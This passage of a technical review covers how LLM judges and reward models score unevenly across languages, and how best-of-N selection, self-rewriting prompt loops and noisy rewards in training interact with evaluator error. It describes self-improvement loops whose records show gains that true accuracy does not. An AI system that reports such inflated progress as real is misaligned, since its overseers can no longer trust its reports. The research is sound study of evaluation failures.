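More recent judges still disagree with native speakers quite often. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, collected 1,500 responses to harmful requests in six African languages. Three native speakers labelled each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection (an off-target reply, often from a model that had misunderstood the request). The table gives the share of responses on which a judge matched the majority label:

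| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yorùbá | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

Akinode and colleagues attribute the low agreement in Amharic partly to its script, which language models split into many small pieces. The mix of responses may matter as much. People labelled 62% of the Swahili responses as refusals, which are easy to recognize, but only 15% of the Amharic ones. A judge that called every Amharic response a deflection would have been right about 60% of the time, roughly as often as the real judges. The study also has no English comparison, so it can't show how much agreement these judges lose outside English.

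### Inflated, compressed and noisy scores

An evaluator can treat a language differently in at least three ways. It can raise every score, which is a constant bias. It can pull good and bad responses towards the middle of the scale. Or it can give the right scores on average, but with more noise. The invented example below assumes that all good responses are equally good, all bad ones are equally bad, and errors are independent and bell-shaped:

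| Scores in the language | Average for good responses | Average for bad responses | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on pairs | Bad responses scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in English | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 92% | 16% |
| Inflated | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 92% | 25% |
| Compressed | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 76% | 31% |
| Noisier | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 76% | 31% |

Inflation doesn't affect accuracy on pairs, but it lets more bad responses pass a fixed threshold. Compression and extra noise have the same effects in the last two columns and differ only in their averages. A study that scores only bad responses can't distinguish inflation from compression, because both raise the average score of those responses.

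Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used four judges and four reward models to score only bad responses, taken from the rejected answers in Gureja and colleagues' benchmark. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest. Their scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text. Two newer judges showed the same pattern on safety prompts, with a gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages of 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

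With one threshold for all languages, the Skywork reward model accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It picked the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. If only the bad responses had scored higher in Ukrainian, this accuracy would have fallen to about 74% or lower, assuming bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both languages. The good responses probably scored higher too, so at least part of the gap in acceptance comes from inflated scores for good and bad responses alike.

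In tests by Zhou and colleagues, reward models also became worse at telling good chat responses from bad ones. URM's accuracy fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, and Skywork's fell from 99% to 74%, although the paper emphasizes that accuracy stays high across languages.

Son and colleagues found compression in a much wider set of languages. They used reading-comprehension tests that people had translated into 122 languages, and made bad versions by mixing up passages, questions and answers from different tests. In languages with less web text, the good tests scored lower and the bad ones higher. For each evaluator, they divided the gap between the average good and bad scores in each language by the largest gap in any language, then averaged the results. An evaluator with the same gap in every language would get 1. Proprietary judges got about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward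 models rarely got above 0.6.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each language's scores would correct inflation but not compression or noise. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the differences in acceptance rates between languages shrank by 61% on average. Some of the remaining difference came from how widely scores were spread in each language. Particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores. If an evaluator gives the same score every time, these errors are fixed, and no correction applied to a whole language can remove them.

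### Possible causes

Weak comprehension explains some errors. Prometheus gave a coherent test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 out of 5 in Malayalam, because the question seemed "disconnected from the passage". It gave an incoherent test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, praising a connection that didn't exist. Son and colleagues found both kinds of error repeatedly in Prometheus's written feedback.

The safety results also fit this explanation. Galician has little text on the web, but it is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, and evaluators did about as well in it as in Italian. They did much worse in Basque, which has no close relatives.

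Zhou and colleagues tested the related idea that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured how improbable each response was under the reward model's underlying language model. Languages with less probable text got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. URM's uncertainty estimates were also higher in the higher-scoring languages, so a training method that penalizes uncertain scores could penalize those languages most. But within a single language, less probable chat responses tended to score lower, so uncertainty about individual responses can't fully explain the inflation.

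A shortage of preference data would affect reward models more than judges, which is what Gureja and colleagues found. In a rough comparison based on their results, URM was about 14 points more accurate than a judge from the same family of 8-billion-parameter Llama models in Spanish, German, Arabic and Persian, 9 points more accurate in Hindi, and no more accurate in Hebrew. Since developers train reward models mainly on English, what the models learn from preferences seems to carry over well to some languages and hardly at all to others. Direct tests are rare, because few people have trained reward models on preferences in many languages. *mR3* (2025), which introduces one such family of models, calls research in this area "highly limited".

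Translation errors probably account for only a few points of the difference between languages. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1–3 points, far less than the 19-point range across languages for Tülu 2.5. Native speakers asked to choose between the translated responses agreed with the original labels 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. Agreement rose to 94–98% after the researchers removed faulty items and discussed disagreements with the annotators. If 5% of labels are still wrong, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% would score 77%. The reading-comprehension tests also showed compression, even though people had translated them.

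Translated benchmarks may still miss problems that matter in practice. Son and colleagues had five reward models choose among 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' rankings on MM-Eval, which avoids translating whole datasets, predicted how well they chose ($R^2 = 0.85$), but their rankings on the English benchmark and its translation did not. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

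Speakers of different languages may also want different answers. A translated benchmark keeps the English labels, so it doesn't reflect any such differences. Gureja and colleagues found Indonesian items where a native speaker disagreed with the label. In one, the choice was between tips on beating a chess opponent and a refusal to help "destroy" one. But many of the disagreements were about whether to prefer a helpful answer or a safe refusal, which English speakers also dispute. Different preferences also can't explain the compressed scores, since a reading test with the wrong passage is bad in any language. MM-Eval's chat test uses rankings made by people in each language, but it has only 40 to 97 pairs per language and includes no low-resource languages.

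### How often researchers check their judges

Anyone using a judge in a new language can compare some of its verdicts with those of native speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys how often researchers do this. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, found 650 papers that mentioned language-model judges. Of these, 33 used a judge to assess outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings.

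| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with human or reference labels in at least one of the languages judged | 23 |
| Consistency only | 2 |
| None | 8 |

The figure of 23 overstates how many judges had been validated in every language where researchers used them. In one of those papers, researchers built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers with no check used judges in low-resource languages. One covered Nepali, another Yorùbá, and the third 18 languages including Telugu and Swahili.

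Studies that did check found problems similar to those above. According to the survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges' direct scores agreed less with people's in Bengali and Odia, and that agreement also fell on responses involving cultural detail. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people's opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

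## What happens when the highest-scoring of many answers is chosen?

Best-of-N selection usually picks an answer whose score is too high. Even if the scoring errors average zero over all the answers, they average above zero over the winners, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to win. If some answers have noisier scores than others, selection also favours the noisier ones and can do worse than a random pick.

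### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this overstatement the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their opening example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimate has a bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks the highest-rated option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

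Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

(Their original paper had a simulation error and put the overstatement at a gap of 1 at only 0.22.)

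The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of 4 scores is too high by 1.03σ on average, the highest of 16 by 1.77σ and the highest of 1,000 by 3.24σ. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on the average overstatement for N options, which holds even if the options differ in quality.

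When every option is equally noisy, the highest score is still the best choice. Suppose that true rewards have a standard deviation of τ, and write $\kappa_N$ for the average maximum of N standard bell-shaped draws (so $\kappa_{16} = 1.77$). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that a perfect selector would get an average true reward of $\tau\kappa_N$ above the mean. A noisy one gets

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}\,\kappa_N$$

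Suppose answer quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and quality has a standard deviation of τ = 1. If the highest-scoring of 16 answers is chosen, its true quality would average 1.58 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.79 when they have a standard deviation of 2. A perfect selector would average 1.77. The winning scores would average 1.97 and 3.95. Heavy noise therefore loses more than half the benefit of selection and makes the winning score greatly overstate the answer's quality, but taking more samples still helps.

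### When some options are noisier than others

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse*, about an idea of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, with noise of 2 in their estimates. The other five are worth −20 each, with noise of 100 in their estimates. No estimate is biased.

The chance that a bad action gets the highest estimate can be worked out in a few steps:

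1. The highest estimate among the five good actions averages 10 + 1.16 × 2 = 12.3, and it varies little.
2. A bad action stays below 12.3 if its error is less than 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations. The probability of this is 62.7%.
3. All five bad actions stay below 12.3 with probability $0.627^5$, which is 9.7%.
4. A bad action therefore wins about 90% of the time.

The winner's expected true value is 0.903 × (−20) + 0.097 × 10, or about −17, even though its estimated value averages about 99. Choosing at random would give an expected true value of −5.

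Adding more bad actions makes it more likely that one of them is chosen. A single bad action among the five good ones would be chosen 37% of the time. With twenty bad actions, one of them would be chosen 99.99% of the time.

In best-of-N, all the candidates answer the same prompt. If an evaluator is equally noisy on every response to a Swahili prompt, selection helps less in Swahili, but no response has an unfair advantage. The problem in the ten-action example occurs in best-of-N only when the noise differs between responses to the same prompt, perhaps because some are much longer or use an unfamiliar method. It can also occur when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring tenth as training data, because prompts with noisy scores will be overrepresented.

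### Shrinking the noisy scores

If the size of the noise is known, there is a simple correction. Smith and Winkler's remedy, as Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explains, is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and rank the options by the result. Suppose true rewards in region $g$ are bell-shaped, with mean $m_g$ and standard deviation τ, and the evaluator adds unbiased bell-shaped noise of size $\sigma_g$. The best estimate of the true reward is then

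$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid s] = m_g + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(s - m_g)$$

Multiplying a score's distance from its region's mean by the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) shrinks the score towards that mean, and shrinks noisier scores more. Suppose two regions both have a mean of 0 and τ = 1, but σ is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other. The fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8 in the quieter region and 1/5 = 0.2 in the noisier one. A score of 1.5 in the quieter region becomes 1.2 and a score of 3 in the noisier region becomes 0.6, so the answer from the quieter region now ranks higher.

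Ranking each score against others from its own region would not have been enough. Both scores are in the top 9% for their region, so they would tie, even though the score from the quiet region is better evidence of a good answer.

Now suppose that best-of-N has eight quiet candidates and eight noisy ones:

| How the winner is chosen | Average score of the winner | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
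| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Highest raw score | 3.29 | 0.84 |
| Highest raw score among the quiet eight | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| Highest shrunken score | – | 1.31 |
| Perfect evaluator | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Choosing the answer with the highest raw score selects one with a noisy score 86% of the time, and does worse than discarding the noisily scored half of the answers. Shrinking the noisy scores toward the mean does slightly better than discarding those answers, because occasionally a noisy score is high enough to rank first even after shrinking.

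The correction also solves the ten-action example, without needing to know which actions are bad. If we assume only that all ten true values are scattered around −5 with a standard deviation of 15, the correction preserves 98% of the low-noise estimates' distance from −5 and 2% of the noisy estimates' distance. A bad action would need an estimate of about 770 to be chosen, which is nearly eight noise standard deviations above its true value.

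In practice, the quantities in the formula have to be estimated. The variance of scores within a region is $\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2$, so if the noise variance $\sigma_g^2$ is known, subtracting it gives $\tau^2$. The mean is harder to estimate because the average score in a region includes the evaluator's bias there. If that bias inflates the average, shrinking scores towards it does not remove the inflation.

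Misjudging the noise can also change which answer wins. If we believed σ was 1 instead of 2 in the noisy region, the score of 3 there would shrink only to 1.5 and beat the quiet answer's 1.2. Arbital's entry warns that a wide enough search will find such mistakes, because options whose noise we underestimate are the most likely to keep a high score. Penalizing uncertain scores, another way to discount by noise, has the same weakness.

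### Why the very top of the ranking matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study what happens to the true reward as N grows. Rank all the responses that a model might give to a prompt by their scores, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given response. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$. The average true reward from best-of-N is

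$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This is an average of $Q$ weighted by $Nu^{N-1}$, which reflects how likely the winner is to come from each rank. All ranks count equally when N = 1, but the top 1% of ranks gets 47% of the weight when N = 64.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect. Shrinking scores by region changes the order, which is why it can help. The formula also implies that extra samples can lower $V_N$ only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring responses are worse on average than slightly lower-scoring ones. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect at N = 16, where the winner comes from that group only 1.6% of the time, but at N = 1,000 the winner comes from it 63% of the time.

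Whether $Q$ falls depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose half the responses are right (true reward 1), half are wrong (true reward 0), and the errors have the same distribution for both. A response that scores 5 is either a right answer with an error of 4 or a wrong one with an error of 5. The relative probability of those two errors gives the chance that the response is right:

| Score | Gaussian errors (σ = 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
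|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a higher score is always better evidence of a good answer. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ therefore keeps rising towards the best possible reward as $N$ grows. Laplace errors have a sharper peak and thicker tails, and each extra point of error divides the probability by the same factor. Beyond a certain score, a higher score is therefore no better evidence, and $V_N$ levels off.

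Student-t errors have *heavy tails*, which means that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. An error of 30 is then almost as likely as one of 29, so an extreme score says almost nothing about quality. $V_N$ rises at first but eventually returns to the value of a random pick. In the example with 3 degrees of freedom, the best N is about 11. (Heavy tails can also defeat a KL penalty in training.)

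Improving the evaluator delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with very heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom) and a true reward with a standard deviation of 1, varying the correlation between score and true reward. At a correlation of 0.5, the true reward peaked at N = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512. At 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.30. Gui and colleagues also show that mixing in even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings $V_N$ back to the average, so no test up to a given N can rule out a fall at some larger N.

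### Noise on bad answers

Those results assume that the errors are equally noisy on good and bad answers. Without that assumption, best-of-N can fail badly even when the errors are Gaussian. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise depends on the true reward and is largest at one particular value, the true reward of the chosen answer converges to that value as N grows. With a large enough N, best-of-N therefore returns the answers with the noisiest scores, even if those are mediocre or the worst.

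To see why, look at the logarithm of the probability of a score $s$ from an answer with true reward $r$:

$$-\frac{(s - r)^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} - \ln \sigma(r) + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying out the square gives a term $-s^2/2\sigma(r)^2$, which depends on the true reward only through the noise. The term that favors a higher $r$ grows only in proportion to $s$. The squared term therefore dominates at extreme scores, so a huge score most likely comes from the kind of answer with the noisiest scores.

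Here is the chance that a response is right when, as before, half are right (1) and half are wrong (0), but one kind has noise of 2 and the other noise of 1:

| Score | Wrong answers noisier | Right answers noisier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 45% | 96% |
| 4 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-N selects only the highest-scoring answer. If the scores of right answers are noisy, some will be unfairly low, but this does little harm as long as another right answer scores high. Noise in the scores of wrong answers is more harmful because a wrong answer with an unfairly high score can be chosen. Unfairly low scores for other wrong answers don't make up for this, since those answers would have lost anyway.

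Noise unrelated to quality falls between these cases. In the example with eight quiet and eight noisy candidates, both groups were equally good, and choosing the highest raw score still beat choosing at random by 0.84. The ten-action example was so much worse because all the noisy actions were bad.

Gui and colleagues tested the prediction in twelve simulated settings, with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In half of them the noise was about 7.4 times larger for the best answers than for the worst, and in the other half it was the reverse. Each half covered six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. When the best answers were noisiest, N = 512 gave the highest true reward in all six settings. When the worst answers were noisiest, the true reward peaked and then fell in four of the six:

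- At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94. No true reward exceeds 1.73, so best-of-512 was doing worse than a random pick, which averages 0.
- At a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at N = 32 and fell by 0.60, even though the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly.
- At 0.9 and 0.95, there was no clear fall by N = 512, though the theory predicts one at some larger N.

An accuracy of 83% would look respectable on most of the benchmarks described above, but accuracy gives equal weight to pairs from the whole range of scores, so it can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers.

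Real evaluators may be noisier on bad answers, since correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to answers that look correct. This is a guess that needs checking on real reward models.

### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers. With each reward model, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer showed no statistically clear fall as the number of answers to choose from grew to 256.

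When the reward models saw only the answers, without the questions, accuracy clearly fell in one case. With the Tulu-3 8B reward model on competition problems, it peaked when choosing among N = 4 answers and was 6 points lower at N = 256. This may have been partly a formatting problem, because the clear fall disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept.

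They then tested 13 older reward models on PPE's sets of 32 responses, across five tasks: two kinds of knowledge question, mathematics, instruction following and short Python programs. For each of the 65 combinations, they checked whether the four highest-scoring responses were correct more often than the average response. In 59 combinations they were. All six exceptions were on the Python task:

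| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Best N | Fall in correct programs by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

A best N of 1 means that any selection at all did harm. (The evidence is weaker for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B, whose losses might be due to chance.)

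These failures probably have more to do with bias than with uneven noise. Four of the six models ranked pairs less accurately than chance, which independent, symmetric noise can't cause even if it is much larger on wrong programs. The wrong programs that scored highest were also more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more often accompanied by an explanation. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

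There is good evidence that uneven noise could ruin best-of-N, but little evidence that it does so in practice at N up to 32. Problems could still appear at larger N.

Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy. On half of the prompts, they identified combinations where the top four responses were worse than average, and limited N for those to the value that worked best. On the other half, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points for the six failing combinations, compared with always using N = 32. Sampling from all 32 responses, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, worked about as well. Ordinary accuracy on pairs predicted where a limit would help nearly as well as the top-four check did, which is a practical reason to measure accuracy separately for each subject.

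### Redrawn noise and fixed error

When each candidate is scored once and the highest-scoring one is chosen, both random and repeatable errors distort the choice. An error that raises a candidate's score helps it win, whether or not the error would recur if the candidate were scored again.

In Sunkavalli's essay marks, fixed error of 59 points and redrawn noise of 43 combine to 73. If a judge with these errors marks 16 equally good essays once each and we keep the highest, its mark will be too high by about 1.77 × 73 = 129 points. If the same judge marks the winner again, the mark will drop by about 45 points on average, because the lucky part of the redrawn noise disappears. The remaining 84 points come from fixed error, so repeated marking will not remove them.

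Averaging several marks for every essay before choosing would help more than re-marking the winner, because it could change which essay wins. Averaging three marks per essay reduces the overstatement from 129 to 113 points, but even unlimited marks would leave it at 104.

A fixed error can do its damage in best-of-N only if the model happens to write a response that benefits from it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a limit on how far best-of-N can move from the original model, measured by KL divergence:

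$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) shifts the output distribution away from the model's own by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 nats for N = 64. If the model writes a kind of response that the reward model badly overrates once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.6% of batches of 64 will contain one. Best-of-N cannot make that kind of response more common in the next batch, because it doesn't change the model.

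### Repeated rounds of selection

Many systems select repeatedly, and each round's winners shape the next round's candidates, so the effect of uneven noise can compound. In the example with eight quiet and eight noisy candidates, all equally good, a noisy answer won 86% of the time. If the next 16 candidates are split in that proportion, about 14 will be noisy and 2 quiet, and a noisy one will win 98% of the time.

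Repeated selection is also a problem when the noise is spread evenly across inputs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. The tasks had exact answers, so the noise came from having few items and not from a faulty judge, but the arithmetic of selection is the same in both cases.

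Suppose every rewrite makes the system one point worse, and the noise in the measured change has a standard deviation of one point. Each rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time. With fresh test items in each round, 20 rounds would lead to about three accepted rewrites and a loss of about 3 points. But each accepted rewrite would appear to gain half a point on average, so the system's records would show steady progress.

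Most loops reuse the same test items, so the error in an instruction's score stays fixed instead of being redrawn each time. An instruction that got lucky on those items keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It could block harmful rewrites, but it could also keep a better instruction from replacing a lucky one. Their data are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it. With 16 test items, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in a calculation that assumes fresh items.

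Their main experiment used small Qwen2.5 models, four rewrites per round and 600 separate items to measure true accuracy. By the end, the score on the reused items was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good, and GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, starting from its own best result. TREC is a task of classifying questions, and Banking77 one of classifying bank customers' queries:

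| System | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Using more items made the reports much more accurate, but it didn't reliably produce better instructions. GEPA's true gains were no larger with 256 items, perhaps because scoring each candidate on more items left less of the budget for finding new candidates. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help over whole runs either. They rejected many useful rewrites along with the harmful ones, and on TREC a conventional significance test lowered true accuracy by 7 to 12 points.

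Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items the loop had never used. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check works because the tasks have exact answers. If a judge had scored the new items, any fixed bias toward the winning instruction's style of answer would have raised those scores too.

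## What does noise that is redrawn at each judgement do to training?

Training mostly averages noisy scores, whereas best-of-N takes the highest and so favours lucky ones. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) draws this contrast in a study of a one-billion-parameter model. If an evaluator draws a new error at each judgement, lucky and unlucky errors tend to cancel in training. The noise still hampers training, mostly in the regions where the evaluator is noisy. Those regions need more samples, and the model learns more slowly there when the rewards are right-or-wrong verdicts.

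### Why the errors cancel

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for training a policy on scores. It samples a response, finds the change in the weights that would make that response more likely, and multiplies this change by the score. With perfect scores, the average update is the true gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r^*(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

Now suppose the score is $s = r^* + \xi$, where $\xi$ is redrawn noise.

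1. The average update becomes $g + \mathbb{E}[\xi\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$.
2. For any one response, $\nabla \log \pi$ is a fixed quantity, while $\xi$ averages zero over repeated judgements. Their product therefore averages zero.
3. This holds for every response, so the extra term is zero and the average update is still $g$.

These steps hold even if the noise varies in size, as long as the update is proportional to the score. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses as training data breaks that condition and brings back the optimizer's curse.

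The noise makes each update less precise. If a policy gives a right answer (reward 1) half the time and a wrong one (reward 0) otherwise, and its only adjustable weight is the log-odds of a right answer, the true gradient is 0.25.

| Noise in the scores | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
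| σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 50 |
| σ = 2 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 425 |

The noisier region also disturbs learning in other regions, because all regions share the same weights. If 80% of a batch has σ = 0.5 and 20% has σ = 2, and the gradients are of similar size, the noisy 20% contributes 80% of the added variance.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a general version of this for policies that practise inside a learned simulation. With $K$ independent attempts of $H$ steps each, the gradient estimate stays unbiased, and

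$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $W^2$ is the average, over attempts, of the largest squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$ at any step. A chatbot's response usually gets one score at the end, so $H = 1$ and $\gamma$ can be 0. The added variance is then at most $\sigma^2 W^2 / K$.

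### Better labels or more of them

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can buy a few careful judgements or many sloppy ones. Suppose that labelling one attempt costs $c$ and leaves noise of variance $\sigma^2(c)$. A budget of $B$ pays for $K = B/c$ attempts, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to

$$\Phi(c) = c\,\sigma^2(c)$$

Timor and colleagues work out where this is smallest for three relationships between price and noise:

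| How noise variance depends on cost | Best use of the budget |
|---|---|
| $A c^{-p}$ with $p > 1$ | The most accurate labels available |
| $A c^{-p}$ with $p < 1$ | The cheapest labels, and more of them |
| Falls in a straight line to zero at some finite cost | Either extreme; anything between is worse |
| $\sigma^2_{\text{floor}} + A/c$, so some noise always remains | The cheapest labels, and more of them |

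Calling a judge several times and averaging is the borderline case $p = 1$, because doubling the calls doubles the cost and halves the variance. In this case, judging four responses once each adds as much noise as judging one response four times. Using four responses also reduces the ordinary randomness of sampling, but $\Phi$ doesn't include the cost of generating them.

The noise floor in the last row must be noise that is redrawn at each judgement. The 59-point floor in Sunkavalli's essay marks was fixed error, which more responses will not necessarily average away. Timor and colleagues show that if the rewards have a systematic error, the expected squared error of the gradient is a variance term divided by $K$, plus a term that does not depend on $K$. The second term vanishes when the error is the same for every response to a prompt.

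The theorem assumes that all inputs have the same noise level. When the levels differ, for a fixed total number of judge calls, noise adds the least variance if the number of calls per response is proportional to σ (again assuming gradients of similar size). In the batch above, that means one call per response in the quiet region and four in the noisy one. This takes 1.6 times as many calls as judging every response once and cuts the added variance by 60%. Spreading the same calls evenly would cut it by 38%.

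### Right-or-wrong rewards that sometimes flip

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Let $a$ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $b$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

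For a given true label, these errors do not average to zero, because a flip can only lower a right answer's score or raise a wrong one's. Flips therefore compress the scores, as with the language scores described earlier. The constant $a$ raises every answer's score equally, so it does not change the average update. The factor $1-a-b$, known as Youden's $J$, multiplies the whole gradient.

With 5% of verdicts flipped each way, right answers average 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05, which leaves 0.9 of the signal. With 30% flipped each way, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves 0.4. To see what this does to learning, suppose the policy starts at 20% accuracy in both regions, learns each one separately, and follows the average gradient:

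| Region | Signal left | Accuracy when the quiet region reaches 90% | Final accuracy with a KL penalty (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1.0 | 92% | 93% |
| Quiet (5% flips) | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Noisy (30% flips) | 0.4 | 64% | 55% |

The policy needs 2.25 times as many steps in the noisy region as in the quiet one to make the same progress, although it has not learned to exploit any weakness in the verifier there. Progress in the noisy region would eventually catch up without a KL penalty, but the penalty makes the gap permanent. The penalty is equally strong in both regions, while the reward that offsets it is less than half as large in the noisy one, so the policy stops closer to its starting point there.

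### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each response's *advantage*, the number that replaces the raw score in the update, is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{standard deviation}(s)}$$

If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the three accepted responses each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77.

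Dividing by the standard deviation normally boosts the signal on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, where the rewards barely vary. Flips keep the rewards varied and so remove much of that boost. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the share of the gradient that survives is

$$(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

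where the two σs are the standard deviations of the rewards without and with flips. For large groups, this gives:

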